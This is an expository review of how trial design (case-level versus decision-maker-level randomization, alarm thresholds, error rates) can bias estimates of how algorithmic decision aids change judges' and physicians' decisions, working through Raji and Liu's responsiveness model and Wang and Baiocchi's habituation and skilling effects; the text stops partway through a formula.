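# Cognitive Biases Induced by Experimental Design in Studies of Algorithm-Assisted Decisions

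## What a trial of a decision aid measures, and how its design can change the answer

A decision aid is a predictive model that gives a person a prediction or recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. Judges in many American jurisdictions read a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and hospital physicians receive alarms about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The judge or physician is the decision maker, and each defendant or patient is a case. To learn what an aid does, researchers compare the decisions people make with and without it, ideally in a randomized trial. But the trial's design can change how much people rely on the aid, and therefore the measured effect. People may rely on it more or less than they would at work if it appears on only some cases, raises many false alarms, or is tested in a laboratory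 task where mistakes have no consequences.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a model first on stored records, counting how often its predictions match what happened. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that these scores measure how the model performs alone, not what would happen if a person used it as an assistant. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, observes that a diagnostic aid, unlike a laboratory analyser, gives the physician an interpretation rather than a number to interpret, and that this interpretation enters the physician's own deliberation. An accurate model may therefore fail to improve decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, trace many such failures to the setting, since designers may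 overlook the discretion of the staff who use the model, and staff who disagree with its purpose may ignore it.

A hypothetical emergency department shows how weak the link is. A physician sees 100 patients and must admit each one or send the patient home. Without the aid, she would admit 40. The aid recommends admitting those 40 and 20 more. Of the additional 20, 16 need a bed and 4 do not. The physician and the aid agree on the other 80 patients and are right about 70 of them. The aid is therefore correct for 86 patients, and the physician alone for 74.

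With the same aid, which is 86% accurate, she could end up almost anywhere in that region. If she followed its advice whenever it was right and rejected it whenever it was wrong, she would decide 90 cases correctly and beat the aid. If she did the reverse, she would decide 70 correctly and do worse than without the aid.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use the term responsiveness for the probability that a decision maker adopts the recommendation when her own decision would have differed. Suppose the physician cannot tell good advice from bad and adopts both equally often. Her results then depend on responsiveness alone:

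| Responsiveness | Patients admitted, of 100 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 40 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 83 |
| 1 | 60 | 86 |

### What the trial compares

Statisticians describe this comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has two potential decisions, the one the physician would make with the aid and the one she would make without it. For the 80 patients on whom she and the aid agree, the two are identical. For a contested patient, they may be "admit" with the aid and "send home" without it. The treatment effect is the average difference between the two decisions over all patients. At a responsiveness of 0.5, the physician admits 50 patients with the aid and 40 without it, so the effect is 10 percentage points.

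A physician decides only once for each patient, so nobody can observe her decision for the same patient both with and without the aid. Researchers therefore randomly assign which patients she sees with the aid. This makes the aided and unaided groups alike on average, so the difference in their admission rates estimates the treatment effect.

Researchers can define an effect on patients' health in the same way, with one more step, because the physician sees the recommendation but the outcome is measured in the patient. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the aid affects the patient's health only through the physician's decision. A trial may therefore find no effect on health because the aid presents its advice poorly, even if its predictions are good.

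Two potential decisions per patient, one with the aid and one without, are enough only if the physician's decision for one patient does not depend on whether the aid appeared for any other. Such dependence is called interference. The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) rules it out, and also requires that the treatment come in a single version, so that "with the aid" means the same thing every time. Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, assumed no interference for a trial of a bail risk score with a judge in Wisconsin.

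In a drug trial, one patient's tablet rarely changes what another patient's tablet does. In a trial of a decision aid, the same person handles many cases and remembers them, so it is much harder to believe that using the aid on one case doesn't affect decisions on others. If earlier cases matter, the tenth patient has 1,024 potential decisions instead of two, one for every pattern of aided and unaided cases among the first ten. "The treatment effect" then has no single value until the researcher specifies which patterns to compare. A hospital deciding whether to buy the aid usually wants to know the full-deployment effect, which compares using the aid on every case with using it on none. Wang and Baiocchi call this the global treatment effect, and Raji and Liu call it the average treatment effect under total treatment.

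In the emergency department example, suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 200 patients, so that the physician sees about 100 with the aid and 100 without. Suppose also that a physician who sees the aid for half her patients follows it in half of the cases where she disagrees with it, while one who sees it for every patient comes to follow it in three quarters of them. In the trial, she admits 50 of every 100 patients with the aid and 40 of every 100 without it, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. In full deployment she would admit 55, and the effect would be 15 points. Or suppose constant recommendations wear down her patience, so that in full deployment she follows the aid in only a quarter of these cases. The effect would then be 5 points. The trial's estimate is 10 points in both cases, and enrolling 20,000 patients would make it more precise but would not remove the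 error.

Decisions in the unaided cases can shift too. After some weeks, the physician may notice that the aid keeps recommending admission for a certain kind of patient, and start admitting such patients even when the aid is hidden. This effect of earlier work with the aid on later decisions is called carryover. If carryover raises her unaided admissions from 40 to 44, the estimated effect of the aid falls from 10 points to 6, even though the aid has changed more of her decisions.

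Tossing a coin for each patient is case-level randomization. Decision-maker-level randomization instead assigns each physician at random to one condition or to a set sequence of conditions. In its simplest form, some physicians always have the aid and others never do, so each works much as she would in a hospital that had adopted the aid or in one that had not. This kind of trial needs many more physicians because each has her own habits.

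### Names for the ways people use advice badly

Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. At a responsiveness of 0.5, the physician follows 2 of the 4 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 of the 16 right ones.

That count leaves out ten patients about whom she and the aid make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, which, read literally, includes those ten. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), drawing on work by Schemmer and colleagues, counts a case only if the person's first decision was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. The literal definition gives twelve instances here and the stricter one gives two. The stricter count better shows what the aid changed, but it requires recording a first decision, and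 asking people for one may change how they treat the advice that follows. Agreement alone is an even poorer measure because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, it does not separate people who rely on an aid from people who happened to think the same. Here, the physician would agree with the aid on 80 patients even if she never saw its advice.

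Over- and underreliance describe what people do. Other terms describe why they do it.

Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. A physician shows it when she admits a patient despite reassuring test results because the aid recommends admission. Following a wrong instruction is called a commission error. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, also covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

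Anchoring is the pull of a final judgment towards a value seen or stated earlier. If a judge would have set bail at $1,000 but sets it at $4,000 after an aid suggests $5,000, the judge has anchored on the aid. People can also anchor on their own earlier judgments. A radiologist who has already written "benign" may revise that judgment too little when the aid then marks a tumour.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms human judgment. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) credits the term to Dietvorst and colleagues. For example, a loan officer might see a decision aid misjudge one applicant and ignore it from then on, even though it errs less often than she does. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) names a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes as one possible cause.

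Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to an aid after many alarms or errors. A nurse who has answered thirty false sepsis alarms in a week may silence the next one without reading it.

The literature uses the names of these biases loosely. Wang and Baiocchi, for instance, list automation bias and anchoring as other names for overreliance, and alert fatigue as a medical name for underreliance. This section keeps the terms distinct because different features of a trial cause different biases.

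Counting wrong decisions does not establish any of these biases. On the contested patients the aid is right 16 times in 20, so a physician who cannot tell which recommendations are bad does best by following all of them. She will then overrely four times, with good reason. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers may attribute poor performance to bias only if they gave participants the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. The standard is the best choice given that information, regardless of the outcome. Raees and Papangelis do not call wholesale acceptance appropriate reliance, since the person complies without discriminating between good and bad advice. That is a fair criticism of how the person and the aid perform together, which could improve if the display helped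 her tell the cases apart, but it isn't evidence that she reasons badly.

### Biases a trial should capture and biases a trial creates

"Bias" has two meanings in this field. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in a person's judgment, while a biased estimate is wrong on average, however many times the researcher repeats the trial. Either can occur without the other. Suppose physicians will trust an aid too much in daily practice, and trust it too much to the same degree in the trial. The resulting bad admissions are part of the aid's real effect, so a good trial should count them. If a researcher trained the participants not to trust the aid too much, with no plan to train the hospital's staff, the trial would overestimate the aid's benefit.

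A trial misestimates a decision aid's effect when its design causes behaviour, or changes its strength, in a way that the planned use would not. Suppose a hospital plans a sepsis alarm that will sound for one patient in 20. To collect alarms faster, the researchers lower the threshold for the trial so that the alarm sounds for one patient in four. Within weeks the nurses are ignoring it, and the trial finds almost no effect on treatment. That result is misleading about the planned alarm, because the trial's lower threshold caused the nurses' fatigue. If the hospital had always planned to run the alarm at one in four, the same result would be very useful, because it would reveal a problem with the planned alarm itself.

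A trial can also miss a bias that will develop in deployment. A two-week trial of the busy alarm might end before anyone tires of it, and the estimate would then be too high.

Whether a behaviour is a bias caused by the trial or part of the aid's real effect therefore depends on the intended deployment. The 10 points measured in the emergency department would be correct for a hospital that planned to show the aid for a random half of its patients permanently. When a trial differs from deployment in several ways at once, a researcher may be able to say only that a bias exists. Sánchez draws this conclusion about a mammography experiment that used a simulated aid, an error rate far above that of systems in clinical use, and readings with no consequences for any patient. In Sánchez's view, such a study can show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but cannot estimate the size of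 the effect in routine screening.

### The design choices

Raji and Liu formally model how an experimenter can shift participants' responsiveness to a decision aid, and they single out three design choices: which cases get the aid, how often it recommends action, and how often it is right. Raees and Papangelis, comparing published experiments, also record whether participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, whether they are novices or experts, and whether the aid is real or simulated. Payment and instructions matter too because, according to Hullman and colleagues, participants who do not know how they will be scored have to guess at the goal. Different people guess differently, so the results mix those guesses with any real difference in how they use the aid.

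| Design choice | Typical form in a trial | Bias it may trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of randomization | Lots for each case, so one person works both with and without the aid | Carryover into unaided cases; ignoring the aid for the sake of consistency |
| Share of cases aided | Half the cases, where deployment would cover all | Weaker or stronger reliance than constant use would produce |
| Alarm threshold | A low threshold, to collect alarms quickly | Alert fatigue |
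| Accuracy and placement of errors | More errors than in real use, or errors bunched early or late | Algorithm aversion after early errors; automation bias after a run of good advice |
| Timing of advice | Advice before, or after, the person's own first decision | Anchoring on the aid's value, or on one's own |
| Repeated viewing of cases | The same case once without the aid and once with it | Anchoring on a remembered answer |
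| Task | A simulated case with no consequences | Overreliance or underreliance from reduced effort |
| Participants | Novices in place of professionals | Overreliance where people doubt their own judgment |
| Payment and instructions | Flat pay, or no stated scoring rule | Apparent over- or underreliance from a mistaken idea of the goal |

Every trial involves all nine design decisions at once, and a single decision can push reliance in opposite directions. For example, showing the aid on every case gives people time to get used to it and work it into their routine, but it also doubles the number of alarms they hear compared with showing it on half the cases.

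## A formal model in which reliance depends on the design

Earlier studies of judges and risk scores mostly treated a judge's willingness to follow the score as a fixed trait that varied between judges but not between experiments. Raji and Liu instead let it depend on what the judge has already seen of the score, and therefore on the experimenter's choices. Their model is small enough to solve by hand. If judges react as they assume, the model gives the direction and size of the error in an experiment that shows the score for only some of each judge's cases.

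### How the judge decides

A judge hears cases one at a time and either detains each defendant until trial or releases them. For every defendant she has a default decision, the one she would make without the aid. The aid's prediction also implies a recommended decision, through guidelines on which scores call for detention. Her actual decision follows three rules:

- If she cannot see the aid, she makes her default decision.
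- If she sees the aid and it agrees with her default, she makes that decision.
- If she sees the aid and it disagrees, she adopts its recommendation with probability J and keeps her default with probability 1 − J.

J is her responsiveness. Since it applies only to disagreements, she will side with the aid more often than J alone suggests.

Raji and Liu define ρ (rho) as the average difference between the recommended and the default decision, counting detention as 1 and release as 0. If the judge would detain 300 of 1,000 defendants by default, and the aid recommends detaining those 300 and 200 others, ρ is 0.2. The treatment effect is ρ × J.

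Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in ρ. If an aid recommends detaining 100 people the judge would release and releasing 100 she would detain, its ρ is zero. It then has no average effect at any level of responsiveness, although it might change 200 decisions. Raji and Liu's results assume that ρ is positive.

### Three influences on responsiveness

Responsiveness starts at a baseline, b, and changes with the judge's experience of the aid in earlier cases. Raji and Liu propose three versions and analyse them separately, though they accept that all three influences may act on a judge together. The versions are easiest to follow in linear form, where a single number, a, sets how strongly the judge reacts.

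In the treatment exposure version, a judge who sees the aid more often follows it more:

J = b + a × (share of earlier cases on which she saw the aid)

If b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, responsiveness is 0.3 for a judge who has never seen the aid, 0.5 for one who has seen it on half her cases, and 0.7 for one who has seen it on all of them. The rationale is that people like to decide by a consistent policy. A judge who finds a score in only half her files may ignore it, because using it would mean treating similar defendants differently. If the score is in every file, she can make it part of her routine.

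That is plausible, but the research Raji and Liu cite for it is only distantly related to the claim. It includes Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing, or how the description of a choice changes what people choose. They also cite Luu and Stocker's *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* (2018). In its first experiment, five people judged whether an array of lines was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of a boundary, then reproduced the angle. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had just chosen, as if that choice were known to be correct. They were staying consistent with their own judgment of a single image, without any advice, and the experiment did not examine whether a policy carries over from one case to the next. A preference for consistency could even work against the exposure version, since a judge might keep to her own rule however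 often the score appears.

In the capacity constraint version, warnings wear the judge's responsiveness down:

J = b − a × (share of earlier cases on which she saw a high-risk prediction)

There is direct, though observational, evidence for the idea that a person can act on only so many warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.27 million reminders that 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference, which is some evidence against an explanation based on limited capacity. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may come back at the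 patient's next visit, so low acceptance could produce many reminders as well as the reverse. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year.

Raji and Liu acknowledge findings that point the other way. They cite Buçinca and colleagues and Goddard and colleagues, who suggest that people short of time or attention may rely on an aid more because working out their own answer takes effort. In the model, this would make the parameter *a* negative, and people would be more likely to follow an aid that gives more alerts. In one result they had not expected, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept the other reminders.

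In the low trust version, the judge reacts to mistakes:

J = b − a × (share of earlier cases on which she saw the aid make an error)

This version has the best support. Raji and Liu cite experiments by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Raji and Liu's other example is weaker. They quote a warning about alert fatigue from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which found that the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed two thirds of sepsis cases. That study assessed fatigue by comparing the clinical value of different alerting strategies, which measures the burden on clinicians but not how they responded to it.

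Low trust is also hard to separate from limited capacity in hospital evidence, because the alarms that sound most often tend to be the least accurate. The scoping review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* links frequent, low-specificity alerts to reduced responsiveness. A nurse who ignores such an alarm may be tired of hearing it, or may have learned that it is usually wrong.

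Low trust can operate as the formula requires only if the judge learns whether the aid was right before she hears the next case. Bail judges usually cannot learn this. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime while free. Raji and Liu concede this and suggest medical diagnosis as a closer fit, since the patient's condition eventually becomes clear. But prompt treatment may prevent the illness that an alarm predicted, and the correct alarm will then look false.

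All three versions use a share of earlier cases, regardless of how many there were. In the exposure version, a judge who has seen the aid on two cases out of two is as responsive as one who has seen it on 500 out of 500, so a judge with constant access reaches her final level of responsiveness almost immediately. This version therefore cannot represent a habit that takes months to form. Wang and Baiocchi avoid this restriction by defining separate effects for each point in time.

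### Why the cases are no longer independent

Suppose a judge sees the aid for the tenth defendant on her list. Under the exposure version, with b at 0.3 and a at 0.4, her responsiveness is 0.3 in a trial where she saw the aid for none of the first nine defendants and 0.7 in a trial where she saw it for all nine. If her own judgment about the tenth defendant differs from the aid's recommendation, she is therefore 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the recommendation in the second trial, although the tenth defendant received the same treatment in both. SUTVA rules out this dependence on other defendants' treatments.

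Raji and Liu state the result generally in Theorem 5.1, under two conditions. The first is that earlier assignments may change the judge's responsiveness in only one direction, and at least one of them must change it. The second is that the judge and the aid must sometimes disagree. The capacity version meets the first condition once the earlier cases include a high-risk prediction, and the low-trust version meets it once they include an error. The conditions are so mild that the theorem nearly restates the model, since decisions depend on the past if responsiveness does. Only one part of SUTVA fails, however, because in the model, whether a defendant commits a new crime still depends only on the decision in that defendant's own case.

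Imai and colleagues tested for spillovers between cases in their Wisconsin trial and found no significant evidence of any, but Raji and Liu argue that such a test cannot detect the interference in their model. The test reshuffles which cases had the aid and checks whether the order mattered, and in every reshuffle the judge still sees the aid on about half her cases. The share of cases with the aid also settles quickly. After 100 coin tosses its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, which moves responsiveness by only 0.02 when a is 0.4. From then on the judge behaves almost exactly like someone whose responsiveness had been fixed at 0.5 all along. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues had acknowledged their test might lack statistical power. A larger trial of the same design would increase power but would not resolve Raji and Liu's objection.

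### The same cases in two different trials

Raji and Liu next imagine two identical judges who each hear half of a set of cases. They compare two trials in which the same half of the cases get the aid. Under case-level randomization, each judge sees the aid on half of her cases. Under decision-maker-level randomization, one judge sees it on all of hers and the other on none. In both trials, the analyst subtracts the detention rate in unaided cases from the rate in aided ones.

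In the exposure version, a judge under case-level randomization has on average seen the aid on half of her earlier cases, so her expected responsiveness is b + a/2. Her decisions therefore move away from her defaults by an average of ρ(b + a/2) in aided cases and not at all in unaided cases, so the estimated effect is ρ(b + a/2).

Under decision-maker-level randomization, the aided judge has seen the aid on every earlier case, so her responsiveness is b + a. The other judge makes her default decisions throughout. Because the judges are identical, these decisions show what the aided judge would have done without the aid. The estimated effect is therefore ρ(b + a), which equals the effect of full deployment.

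If b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, the case-level trial gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the decision-maker-level trial gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In full deployment, the aid would lead to 140 additional detentions per 1,000 defendants, but a court relying on the case-level trial would expect 100. The two results always differ by aρ/2, so the gap grows with the judge's sensitivity to exposure and with the difference between her defaults and the aid's recommendations.

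For the capacity version, let γ (gamma) be the share of cases that the aid rates as high-risk. A judge who sees the aid on half her cases sees high-risk predictions on a share γ/2 of her cases, and one who always sees it sees them on a share γ. The corresponding estimates are ρ(b − aγ/2) and ρ(b − aγ). With b at 0.6, a at 0.3, ρ at 0.2 and γ at 0.5, they are 0.105 and 0.09. The error has changed sign, and the case-level trial now overstates the full-deployment effect, because each judge sees half as many high-risk predictions in the trial as she would if the court adopted the aid.

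The low-trust version has the same algebra, with the aid's error rate, θ (theta), in place of γ. It also assumes that the judge always learns the outcome before the next case and that her decision does not affect the outcome.

| Version | Estimate when each judge sees the aid on half her cases | Estimate when one judge always sees it and one never does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | ρ(b + a/2) | ρ(b + a) | 0.10 against 0.14 (b = 0.3, a = 0.4, ρ = 0.2) |
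| Capacity constraint | ρ(b − aγ/2) | ρ(b − aγ) | 0.105 against 0.09 (b = 0.6, a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2, γ = 0.5) |
| Low trust | ρ(b − aθ/2) | ρ(b − aθ) | 0.108 against 0.096 (b = 0.6, a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2, θ = 0.4) |

Raji and Liu's statement of the last two results has a small flaw. They require a to be less than 1 − b, which keeps responsiveness below 1 in the exposure version. In the other two versions, however, responsiveness can fall below 0. With b at 0.1, a at 0.8 and γ at 0.5, a judge who always saw the aid would have a responsiveness of −0.3, which is not a probability. Requiring a to be no greater than b in those two versions fixes this, and their examples in the table satisfy both conditions.

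More seriously, a court running a single case-level trial would not know which row of the table applied to it. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10 and ρ is 0.2, which implies a responsiveness of 0.5. If the judge is the one from the exposure example, the full-deployment effect is 0.14. If she instead follows the capacity version with b at 0.6, a at 0.25 and γ at 0.8, her responsiveness in the trial is also 0.5, but the full-deployment effect is 0.08. If both influences are at work, they may cancel partly or entirely. If they cancel entirely, the trial's estimate equals the full-deployment effect, but only by coincidence.

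### How much depends on the straight line

In the linear exposure version, a trial that shows the aid on half of each judge's cases can understate the full-deployment effect by at most a factor of two, provided b is not negative. The case-level estimate divided by the full-deployment effect is (b + a/2)/(b + a), which is then at least one half. It equals one half only when b is zero, meaning that a judge new to the aid would ignore it completely. The same limit holds if responsiveness rises steeply at first and then levels off. The possible understatement grows as the aid is shown less often, and a trial that showed it on a tenth of cases could understate the effect tenfold.

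Overstatement has no such limit, even with a straight line. In the capacity version with a and b both at 0.4 and γ at 0.9, responsiveness is 0.22 in the half-aided trial and 0.04 in full deployment, so the trial would overstate the effect more than fivefold.

Raji and Liu also describe all-or-nothing versions. In the exposure form, the judge always follows the aid when her exposure is above a threshold and never follows it below. If the threshold is 60% of cases, a judge who sees the aid on half her cases stays below it, except perhaps for a few early cases when chance may have given her a run of aided ones, and the trial's estimate is close to zero. In full deployment she would follow every recommendation, and the effect would be 0.2. If the threshold were 40%, the same trial would correctly estimate the full effect.

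If a judge stops relying on the aid after seeing too many high-risk predictions, a trial could overstate the aid's effect, which is the worse error for a court. Suppose she follows the aid as long as she sees high-risk predictions on fewer than 30% of her cases, and ignores it otherwise. With γ at 0.5, she sees such predictions on 25% of cases in a trial where half her cases are aided, so she follows every recommendation. After the court adopts the aid for all cases, she sees them on 50% and follows none. The estimated effect in the trial is 0.2, even though the aid has no effect once adopted.

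A trial that gives judges the aid on half their cases measures only one point on this curve, which is not enough to tell whether the curve is a line or a step. To find its shape, an experimenter would have to give some judges the aid on a quarter of their cases, others on half and others on all. Raji and Liu point out that economists already vary the share in this way when they face interference. In labour-market studies, they treat different proportions of job seekers in different places, and each judge could be treated like a local labour market.

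### What happens with real judges

The derivation assumes that the two judges are identical. Real judges differ in how readily they detain people, so a study with only one judge in each condition could not separate the effect of the aid from the difference between the judges.

Suppose one judge detains 30% of defendants by default and another detains 20%, and the true full-deployment effect is 0.14 for both. If the stricter judge is randomly assigned the aid, she detains 44% and the estimate is 0.24. If the more lenient judge is assigned it, she detains 34%, the stricter judge detains 30% without it, and the estimate is 0.04. The two possible estimates average 0.14, so the design is unbiased in the technical sense, but a single trial produces only one of them. Under case-level randomization, each judge is compared with herself, and the estimate would be close to 0.10 however much the judges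 differed.

The choice is therefore between a case-level trial, which has a consistent, moderate bias, and a trial that randomizes judges, which is right on average but very imprecise when there are few of them. If default detention rates vary between judges with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each group needs 13 judges to bring the standard error from that source below 4 points, the size of the case-level trial's error in the exposure example. Many courts and hospital departments do not have 26 decision makers available, so a half-aided trial may be the better choice for them even if the exposure version is true.

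Raji and Liu chose values for a, b and the thresholds rather than estimating them from anyone's behaviour, and used them in simulations on the Wisconsin bail data to show how far an estimate might move. Their closest thing to a test is a weak day-by-day correlation in the same data between how often the judge saw the score and how often he or she agreed with it, which they describe as far from conclusive. The model shows that a case-level trial can be badly wrong, and in which direction under each account of the judge, but not how wrong any actual trial has been.

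It also leaves out several things that would alter the answer:

- Unaided decisions never change. Raji and Liu mention that a judge might work out the score's pattern and apply it to files without a score, but their formulas do not include this carryover. It would shrink the case-level estimate further in the exposure version, and offset some of the overstatement in the other two.
- Good and bad advice share a single J. The model therefore cannot show a judge learning to tell them apart, and a judge weary of high-risk warnings becomes equally deaf to recommendations for release.
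- The results concern decisions and not their consequences. Wang and Baiocchi make this criticism, and it matters in practice, because 40 additional detentions may be 40 prevented crimes or 40 people jailed for nothing.

Wang and Baiocchi also object that Raji and Liu propose no alternative effect to estimate and no design that would remove the bias. This is slightly harsh, since Raji and Liu name the effect under total treatment as the likely target and use decision-maker-level randomization as their comparison. But they do not work out how many judges such a trial would need or how to track a judge's responsiveness over time.

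In Raji and Liu's formula for the capacity version, γ can rise while ρ stays fixed, but both depend on the same predictions, so changing the alarm threshold can change both. If the aid recommends detention whenever it predicts high risk, and the judge would detain 30% of defendants by default, then ρ is γ − 0.3. Lowering the threshold so that γ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 doubles ρ from 0.2 to 0.4. In full deployment, the judge's responsiveness falls from 0.45 to 0.39, but the effect on detention rises from 0.09 to 0.156 because the aid contests more of her decisions. An experimenter who saw the larger effect might conclude that the judge had become more responsive to the aid, when she had become less so. Raji and Liu's main text reports a smaller simulated effect at a lower threshold, but an appendix reports a larger one.

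### When staff are the limit

Raji and Liu support the capacity version partly by citing Boutilier, Jonasson and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, but the effect in that work comes from longer waits, not from changes in anyone's judgment, fatigue or trust. Boutilier and colleagues study programmes in which a limited staff, such as health workers, provides a service on demand, and they model the staff as a queue. When more people enter the treatment group and the staff stays the same size, each person waits longer and the treatment does less good.

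This is still interference, because one participant's assignment to the treatment group affects what another participant receives. It also means that enrolling more people, the usual advice when a trial is too small to detect an effect, may shrink that effect unless the trial also adds staff.

The same limit applies to a decision aid whose alerts create work for somebody. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, of whom 10% would request a service unprompted and 60% would request it if an algorithm flagged them. There are 10 places, which the provider allocates at random among those who ask. At full scale, the algorithm flags 40 people, which produces 30 requests on average, so a third of those who ask get a place. A flagged person then has a 20% chance of receiving the service and an unflagged person about 3%, a difference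 of 17 percentage points. If a pilot flagged only 10 people, there would be about 15 requests, the chances would be 40% and 7%, and the difference would be 33 points. The flag's effect on who receives the service is therefore twice as large in the pilot, even though people are just as likely to respond to a flag in both cases.

A shortage of places and a judge's fatigue thus both make the effect larger in a pilot than in full deployment. They call for different remedies, and an experimenter could tell them apart by adding staff. In the queue, more staff would shorten waits and increase the effect. In Raji and Liu's capacity version, responsiveness depends on the share of a judge's cases that carry a warning. That share stays the same when a new colleague takes over half of her caseload, so hiring would not make her more responsive. Raising the alarm threshold would, because it reduces the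 share of cases with warnings.

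## Models of repeated exposure, and a trial design that separates its effects

Wang and Baiocchi set out to fill the gaps they found in Raji and Liu's work. They measure outcomes, define four effects that depend on a person's earlier work with the aid, and design a trial that can estimate all four.

### Four effects in place of one

Suppose some physicians are about to decide their fiftieth case, and researchers will record whether each decision is correct. Some physicians had the aid for all of the first 49 cases and the rest for none of them. Within each group, some have it now and some do not. With invented percentages, the results might be:

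| First 49 cases | Fiftieth case | Symbol | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Unaided | Y(0,0) | 74% |
| Unaided | Aided | Y(0,1) | 80% |
| Aided | Aided | Y(1,1) | 83% |
| Aided | Unaided | Y(1,0) | 72% |

The four effects are differences between these rows:

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ (tau) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 83 − 74 = 9 points |
| Immediate, δ (delta) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 80 − 74 = 6 points |
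| Habituation, Δ (capital delta) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 83 − 80 = 3 points |
| Skilling, λ (lambda) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 72 − 74 = −2 points |

The global effect is the full-deployment effect, measured at one particular case. The immediate effect is the aid's effect on someone who has never used it before, and the habituation effect is the change in that effect after long use. The immediate and habituation effects sum to the global effect, τ = δ + Δ, because Y(0,1) cancels. The skilling effect, which is not part of this sum, is the carryover into unaided work. A negative value means that people who lose the aid decide worse than people who never had it.

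If the hospital withdrew the aid, accuracy would fall 11 points, from 83% to 72%. Nine of those points are the lost benefit of the aid, and only 2 are lost skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that doing worse without a useful tool is not in itself evidence that the tool damaged anyone's competence. The right way to measure lost skill is to compare these people with people who never had the aid.

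Wang and Baiocchi include λ because of worries about deskilling, citing an observational study of colonoscopy among other work. But λ can also be positive. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which practice with AI support improved people's later unaided writing. They also describe a study in which medical trainees who had received AI advice later repeated the system's systematic error in unaided cases, but were slightly more accurate on the kind of case the system had got right. Opposite changes like these could average out to a λ near zero.

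Before the division of τ into two parts was used for decision aids, Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019) proposed it for treatments that people receive repeatedly, in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*. They write λ for habituation, so the symbols in the two papers do not match. One of their examples is a monthly energy report mailed to American households, which cut consumption at first but had a much smaller effect after a few more reports. Another is "ads blindness", users' growing tendency to ignore advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) described how they measured it at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind that article, they traced it to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked.

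### When first use and long use point in opposite directions

A trial that reports only τ can't distinguish an aid that does nothing from one that helps by 6 points at first and loses all 6 with use, because τ is zero in both cases. The distinction matters because the second aid is worth repairing.

When δ is negative and Δ is positive, the aid does harm at first, and people then learn to use it. Whether it helps by the fiftieth case depends on which effect is larger. Wang and Baiocchi suggest either letting people go through this stage in realistic training, before they use the aid on actual patients, or redesigning the display so that it takes less learning.

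When δ is positive and Δ is negative, the initial benefit wears off. People may have started to accept everything the aid recommends, or they may have stopped paying attention to it. These problems need different remedies, but the signs of δ and Δ alone can't distinguish them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews, though the trial's own records would already provide much of the evidence. The software logs a recommendation for every case, even when it is hidden, so researchers can compute how often decisions match it. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the likely problem is overreliance, whereas if both fall, people are probably ignoring good advice.

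A change in τ over time may not be habituation either. Suppose the aid improves accuracy by 6 points at physicians' first case and by 9 at their fiftieth. If physicians who first see the aid at their fiftieth case gain only 6 points, the other 3 come from prior use. If they also gain 9, prior use has contributed nothing, and something else has changed, such as the mix of patients or the physicians' general experience.

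### Three ways for behaviour to change

How wrong would a case-level trial be if people adapted to the aid? Wang and Baiocchi answer this for three simple models. Each describes the probability that a person's decision matches the aid's recommendation. For someone who cannot see the aid, this probability is q. For someone who can, it is

q + g + βS

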